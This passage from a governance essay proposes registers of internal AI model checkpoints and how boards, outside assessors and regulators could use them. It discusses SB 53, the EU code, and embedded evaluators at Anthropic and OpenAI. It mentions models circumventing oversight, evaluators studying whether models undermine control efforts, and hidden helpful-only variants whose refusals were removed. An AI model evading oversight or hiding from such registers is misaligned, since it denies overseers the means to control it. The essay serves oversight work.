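OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 as a single document for both SB 53 and the EU code. The framework covers models that OpenAI makes available to outsiders. It covers internal models only "in some cases", and then only for the risk that a model gets around oversight.

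This seems narrower than California's wording. SB 53 requires an approach to catastrophic risk from internal use, "including" the risk that a model circumvents oversight, so circumvention is only one example. An employee using a helpful-only model to help develop a biological weapon would also be a catastrophic risk from internal use, even though the model would be doing what its user asked and would not need to circumvent anything.

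The gap may be smaller in practice. Other parts of the framework describe staff screening, monitoring and access controls, and OpenAI says its separate Preparedness Framework sometimes goes beyond legal requirements. OpenAI also includes risks from developing and storing models in its general definition of systemic risk. But OpenAI does not define what it means by "in some cases", so readers cannot tell which internal models the framework covers.

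The framework commits OpenAI to recording why it considers each covered model's risks acceptable and which foreseeable changes might invalidate that judgement. In the EU, OpenAI will update a model report if the judgement no longer holds, for example because further training has changed the model's abilities or because OpenAI has integrated the model into its own systems in a riskier way. It also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It won't consider an update necessary if the models' abilities have not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the models meet the code's test for similar safety.

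For the purposes of a register, the planned release of a successor is a weak reason to skip an update, because the older model does not become safer when the successor comes out, and OpenAI may keep using variants of it internally.

In its framework, OpenAI says it protects unreleased weights with encryption, detailed logs and a requirement that several people approve access. The list of protections, which OpenAI says is incomplete, does not mention an inventory of checkpoints or their copies. OpenAI may well keep one to comply with the code, but the framework does not show whether it does.

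### Register fields and the three laws

A complete register would contain much more than a developer needs for legal compliance. In the table below, "required" means a developer must record the information for at least some models, usually those it releases, but not necessarily for each checkpoint. "Implied" means a developer could hardly meet another duty without the information. The column for the code applies only to its signatories.

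| Field in a register entry | California | New York | EU AI Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of each checkpoint | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Location of copies | Implied | Implied | Implied | Required |
| Parent model | Absent | Absent | Implied | Implied |
| Training data | Absent | Absent | Required | Required |
| Later models it helped to develop | Absent | Absent | Absent | Required |
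| Training compute | Implied | Implied | Required | Required |
| Results of risk tests | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Test methods and settings | Absent | Absent | Required | Required |
| Safeguards | Implied | Implied | Implied | Required |
| Permitted uses of a released model | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Staff and purposes permitted internally | Implied | Implied | Implied | Implied |
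| Named owner of each model | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Date of next review | Implied | Implied | Implied | Required |
| Record of deletion | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

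## Sharing the register with boards, auditors and regulators

None of these laws requires a company to hand over a full list of its checkpoints, so a developer with a register can mostly choose who sees it. The people who might ask to see it have different decisions to make, and few of them need every field.

| Audience | Decision | What they need to know | Form of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directors | Whether to accept the risk of keeping or using a model | Most dangerous versions, expired tests, unexplained files | Quarterly summary, with the right to open any entry |
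| Outside assessors | Whether the company's account of its risks is accurate | Everything, including lineage and copies | Full register, read on the company's premises |
| Regulators | Whether to investigate or demand changes | How internal models differ from public ones, their safeguards and uses | Quarterly extract, with the right to inspect the rest |
| The public | Whether to believe the company, and which rules to support | How far internal models exceed public ones, and general safeguards | Published summary |

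### Directors

Directors meet a few times a year and can't read thousands of minimal records. A summary is enough for most meetings, but it might embarrass the managers who write it. Directors should therefore be able to open any entry, and should hear directly from the independent reviewers.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is the best-documented board committee of this kind. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that the committee could delay a release over safety concerns. Under the three-stage process that OpenAI described in November 2026, a board committee also oversees decisions to give staff access to a model. According to *OpenAI要把家底给外人看？* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 金融界, the committee can read the full reports of OpenAI's new outside assessors, including passages that OpenAI removes before publication.

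This access is useful, but the reports cover only what the assessors agreed to examine. OpenAI has not said whether the committee receives a list of models, or whether directors are told about models that stay in research. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in had stayed in research, so a committee told about models only when someone proposed moving them out of research would not have known it existed.

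### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

To judge whether a company's account is right, an assessor needs the same evidence the company used. Until recently, companies gave outsiders much less. For example, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, although it didn't remove anything.

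The terms have since improved. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced employee-like access for a team from METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it would let evaluators see the information and publish their conclusions. The six METR staff have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic can't veto what they publish, though it can require some redactions.

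Those redactions can be extensive. On 5 November METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that between 12 August and 29 October METR saw test scores for unreleased models and internal training metrics, and talked to researchers. METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models. One of the most useful facts was the date each model became available to most employees, which a register would record in its permission field.

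METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence its evaluators found most informative. METR had the right to tell readers that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them. This is a good rule for reviews of a register too. If an assessor examined 40 entries but could discuss only 12, readers should know that, so they don't assume there were no others.

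OpenAI's arrangement, announced on 16 November, is narrower. 金融界 reports that the four assessors can see unreleased models, intermediate training versions, source code, training data and monitoring records, but only as each task requires:

- METR will look for unusual behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far.
- Apollo Research will investigate whether models try to undermine efforts to control them.
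- Goodfire will study the signals inside a model during training.
- Transluce will examine how good OpenAI's own alignment tests are.

The projects are also short. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review. Apollo negotiated the right to publicly explain the limits of its work.

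Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee level" access in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but agrees that the pilot does not meet the promise. None of the four assignments, as 金融界 describes them, is to check whether OpenAI has a complete list of its models, which is the important gap for a register. An assessor can study one training run well without learning what models are stored elsewhere.

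Some critics doubt that these assessors can act as a check. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too small, that it has close social ties to AI companies' staff, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that it accepts no payment for its assessments, but companies do give it access and free use of their models. Anthropic gave up its veto a month after Gyges wrote, which answers part of the objection. The point about authority still stands, since a company can decline to renew a voluntary arrangement. Anthropic's own *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, published in September 2026, notes that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

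### How an outsider could tell that nothing stronger was withheld

The four companies that took part in METR's exercise in early 2026 let METR use their strongest internal models and read the models' raw chains of thought. They also supplied non-public information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which of their non-public information METR could include in the public report, but they had no right to approve the report.

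METR acknowledged that companies could withdraw silently, so readers can't tell whether a fifth one started and then left. It also said that it mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. Partly because it depends on good relations with the companies, it left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its main assessment.

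METR's public summary does not explain how anyone confirmed that the models were the most capable ones. Anthropic's most capable model could have changed during the exercise, which ran from 16 February to 16 March, since the company opened an early version of Mythos Preview to its staff on 24 February. Choosing the most capable model suits a study of what AI agents might do on their own, but for misuse by an employee, a slightly weaker helpful-only model could be riskier.

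An assessor could use a register to check for newer or more capable models instead of only asking the company about them. The serving system can report the hash of the model under test, and the assessor can search the register for entries with later dates, more training compute or higher scores. The assessor could then use job logs to see which model the company's researchers choose for their hardest work. If they prefer a model the assessor didn't know about, the company should explain why.

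All of this would still miss an unregistered model that nobody was running. Spot checks of storage would probably miss it too, since they are poor at finding a single file among thousands.

An assessor can also compare the company's total computing power with the amount its run records account for. This gives good evidence about large new models but almost none about variants. Suppose the company's chips did 5 × 10²⁶ operations of training in six months, and the records account for 4.6 × 10²⁶. The missing 0.4 × 10²⁶ is only a fifth of what the example family's pretraining used, so the company can't have hidden a second run of that size. But if a team could remove a model's refusals with a thousandth of the pretraining compute, the gap would have room for 200 such runs.

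For variants, an assessor has to rely more on people. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessments include discussions with employees and some form of attestation. In its January 2025 post, METR called for much stronger whistleblower protection, to give the public some assurance that companies follow their own policies. A manager might fairly easily leave one model off a list, but would find it harder to keep the researchers who trained it from mentioning it for years.

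### Regulators and national registries

Regulators have to decide whether a company is meeting its duties and whether to look more closely. In 2023 Gillian Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed national registries of large AI models so that governments would know which models existed before writing detailed rules for them. Hadfield then developed the idea with Elliot McKernon, Gwyn Glasser and Deric Cheng in *AI Model Registries*.

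The 2024 version of the proposal is deliberately light. Developers would need no licence and face no new safety standards. For each qualifying model, they would report its size, training compute, data, general design, security, test results, functions and monitoring after deployment, and they would confirm or correct the entry twice a year. The government would keep sensitive information confidential and could fine a company a percentage of its turnover for failing to register. Enforcement would rely mainly on other businesses, which could use only registered models and would have to check that a model was registered.

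Developers would register a model before deploying it publicly. If a government extended the scheme to unreleased models, it would have to change at least four things:

1. **The trigger.** An internal model may have no launch date. The duty could begin when a training run passes a compute threshold, or when staff first use the model. In a 2025 submission to the US government, METR suggested preparing for the possibility of mandatory reports on large training runs as well as deployments.
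2. **Enforcement.** A model with no customers has nobody to check its registration. The government would have to rely on fines, inspections and whistleblowers.
3. **Families.** Developers could keep information up to date for only the most capable models in each family. A helpful-only model might score no higher than the public product and so drop out, unless the government treated missing safeguards as a separate reason to list it.
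4. **Timing.** A company could create an internal model, use it for four months and delete it between two half-yearly updates.

Two of the registries that McKernon and colleagues cite as precedents require registration even if nothing is sold. EU chemicals law requires companies to register substances that they manufacture in quantities above one tonne a year, and US laboratories must register if they hold dangerous pathogens. The strongest argument against copying these registries is that a confidential government database of every developer's unreleased models would be a target for intelligence services that wanted to steal them.

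Giving the regulator an extract and a right of inspection would avoid most of that risk. The company would regularly send it a short list of the internal models that are riskier than public ones, and officials could read the full register at the company's offices. The regulator would need technical staff to use that right, since someone who can't tell a base model from an adapter would learn little from the list or the register.

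The US Congress is considering proposals that come closer to inspection. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), in *Transformer*, describes three, none of them law by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Evaluators working only on those approvals would have little reason to look at a model the company meant to keep internal. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. These evaluators would be much better placed to notice an unlisted helpful-only model, if they could read storage and training records as well as test the models the company showed them. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal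 safety standards.

### A disclosure table for regulators and the public

Charnock and colleagues propose the most detailed list of what companies should disclose about their internal models. Besides items that resemble a register entry, their table covers how much internal computing goes to these models, how long the models work without human direction, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how hard the company has tried to defeat its own safeguards.

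They recognise that companies may not answer everything at once, so they would start with four items:

- the worrying behaviours that the company watches for, and its planned responses
- the main differences in ability between internal and public models
- the safeguards on internal models
- the share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews, and how.

The public could use answers to these four questions without knowing how many checkpoints exist. Charnock and colleagues considered asking for the number of internal deployments active at any time but gave it lower priority, which seems right for a first public report. A regulator should still ask for the number, because it takes almost no effort to report once a register exists, and an unexplained drop from one quarter to the next would be a reason to visit the company.

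One proposal for protecting trade secrets is to give different audiences different amounts of detail. A company could tell auditors and regulators immediately that an internal model belongs to a new family, and tell the public after a short delay. It could also publish a general description of how it uses its models, but share details of its training process only with people bound by confidentiality.

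Charnock and colleagues would also limit disclosures that could add to competitive pressure. If a company revealed that it had moved much of its computing power to internal AI research, rivals might speed up their own, so such figures would be published only in summarised form or kept in private reports.

They suggest a report after any significant change in internal use, and otherwise every 90 days. They expect most of the burden to come at the start, from "constructing and reconciling an inventory" of internal models, but they don't estimate it. In the example family, full entries and links took 26.5 hours, and a year of reviews took 624 hours. If a company already does that work for its own reasons, a quarterly extract would add very little work.

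Charnock and colleagues are less convincing on whether companies will report honestly. They think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, because others can use published statements against them if the statements turn out to be false. But that depends on someone discovering the falsehood, and they acknowledge that outsiders will struggle to verify a report without access to the models and the systems around them. They also say a duty to publish might discourage companies from examining themselves too closely. Managers would also have a reason to choose a vaguer word than "untested" if they expected outsiders to read it.

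### Thieves, rivals and paperwork

A thief could use a full register to choose what to steal, because it would list which models lack refusal training, which have small quantised copies and which servers hold them. Giving the register to a board, three regulators and five assessors would create nine more places to steal it from.

The risk of theft is a good reason not to send the full register to anyone. The field most useful to a thief is the location of each copy, which directors and regulators don't normally need. Assessors do need it to check the company's searches, but they can read it on a company machine. Inside the company, staff could look up one entry at a time, and only a few people could export the whole list. An intruder might still reach the register itself. Having no register would slow the intruder down, but the security team then couldn't tell which models the intruder had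 reached.

Companies also have reason to worry about revealing their strategy, and they already withhold information because of it. On 27 November 2026, the chair of a British parliamentary committee wrote to Anthropic about the redactions in METR's report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied that the redacted information was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers, and refused to give it to the committee. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Lineage records could be even more sensitive, since they would show a rival which training methods the company tried and which it abandoned.

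But withholding details can make a summary misleading even when every statement in it is true. In August, Anthropic's public risk report described the acceleration of its research as "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and included a statement that the company might plausibly exceed it. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public learned this only because METR had both versions of the report. An assessor who has read the full register could likewise state whether a published extract represents it fairly.

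The hardest objection to answer is that a register will produce paperwork without scrutiny. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the kind of failure a form can hide. Anthropic first deployed models with these filters in May 2025, but the filters did not run on the contractors' conversations until April 2026. A register with a single field reading "filters: yes" would have been wrong for eleven months and would have falsely reassured every director and official who received it.

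A separate safeguard status for each setup would have helped only if someone had tested the contractors' setup instead of assuming that it matched the public one. People who receive the register can make such testing more likely by asking for evidence. A director could choose two entries at each meeting and ask the reviewer for the test that supports each "tested" status, and an assessor could ask to see the filter block a harmful request. If no recipient ever does this, the company would be better off spending the staff time on testing.

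### A board summary and a regulator's extract

The invented summary below shows directors where the example family stood on 1 June 2026, after the quarterly search and reviews. It begins with the decision management wants and the reviewer's disagreement, because directors could easily miss them if they came after the totals.

```text
CHECKPOINT REGISTER: SUMMARY FOR THE BOARD
Example family, 1 June 2026

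The request is to allow three more months' use of the long-running agent. The owner recommends allowing this and also giving the agent access to the company's training code. The reviewer recommends allowing it with the agent's current tools only, because no test has covered the agent with access to training code.

VERSIONS WITH A FULL ENTRY             1 March     1 June
Tier 1 (most dangerous)                      5          6
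Tier 2                                       2          2
Tier 3                                       2          2

The new tier 1 version is a merge of the public product and a
helpful-only model. Nobody has admitted making it.

SEARCH OF STORAGE
Files found                              1,031
Registered but missing                       2  (both explained)
Found but unregistered                       8  (7 explained)
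Unrecorded copies of tier 1 versions         1  (research server)
Not searched: 3 copies of the public product held by partners

No Tier 1 reviews are overdue, but two Tier 1 versions have an untested monitor. The monitor test for the virology trial model expired on 1 June, so all use of the model is blocked except repeats of trial tests, and its deletion is planned for September. The merged model's monitor has never been tested, and all use of that model is blocked.

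REVIEWERS' MAIN CONCERN
The security team does not know whether anyone used or copied
the merged model before the search found it.
```

The regulator's extract covers the six versions that are riskier than the public product. A company that reported only its riskiest models might report just the agent and one helpful-only model, and officials would not learn about the merged model.

| Version | Relation to the public product | Refusal training | Session monitor | Internal use | Staff with access |
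|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | Base model from which it descends | Absent | Tested | Starting point for training | 40 |
| V2 | Helpful-only relative | Absent | Tested | Hacking tests | 12 |
| V3 | Helpful-only relative | Absent | Untested | Repeats of virology tests, if needed | 3 |
| V4 | Helpful-only relative | Absent | Tested | Tests of filters | 9 |
| V5 | More capable agent, trained from the same checkpoint | Tested | Tested | Software research, for days at a time | 120 |
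| V6 | Merge with a helpful-only model | Untested | Untested | Blocked, under investigation | 0 |

The company would keep the same labels every quarter, so that officials could see whether V3 was still listed in December. The extract would leave out hashes, locations and training methods, which officials could read at the company's offices if they were worried about V6.

With each extract, the company could also send a single hash computed from the whole register. The hash would reveal nothing about the models, but officials who later inspected the register as it stood when the extract was sent could recompute the hash and detect whether anyone had changed or removed an entry since. They could not use it to detect a model that the company had never entered.
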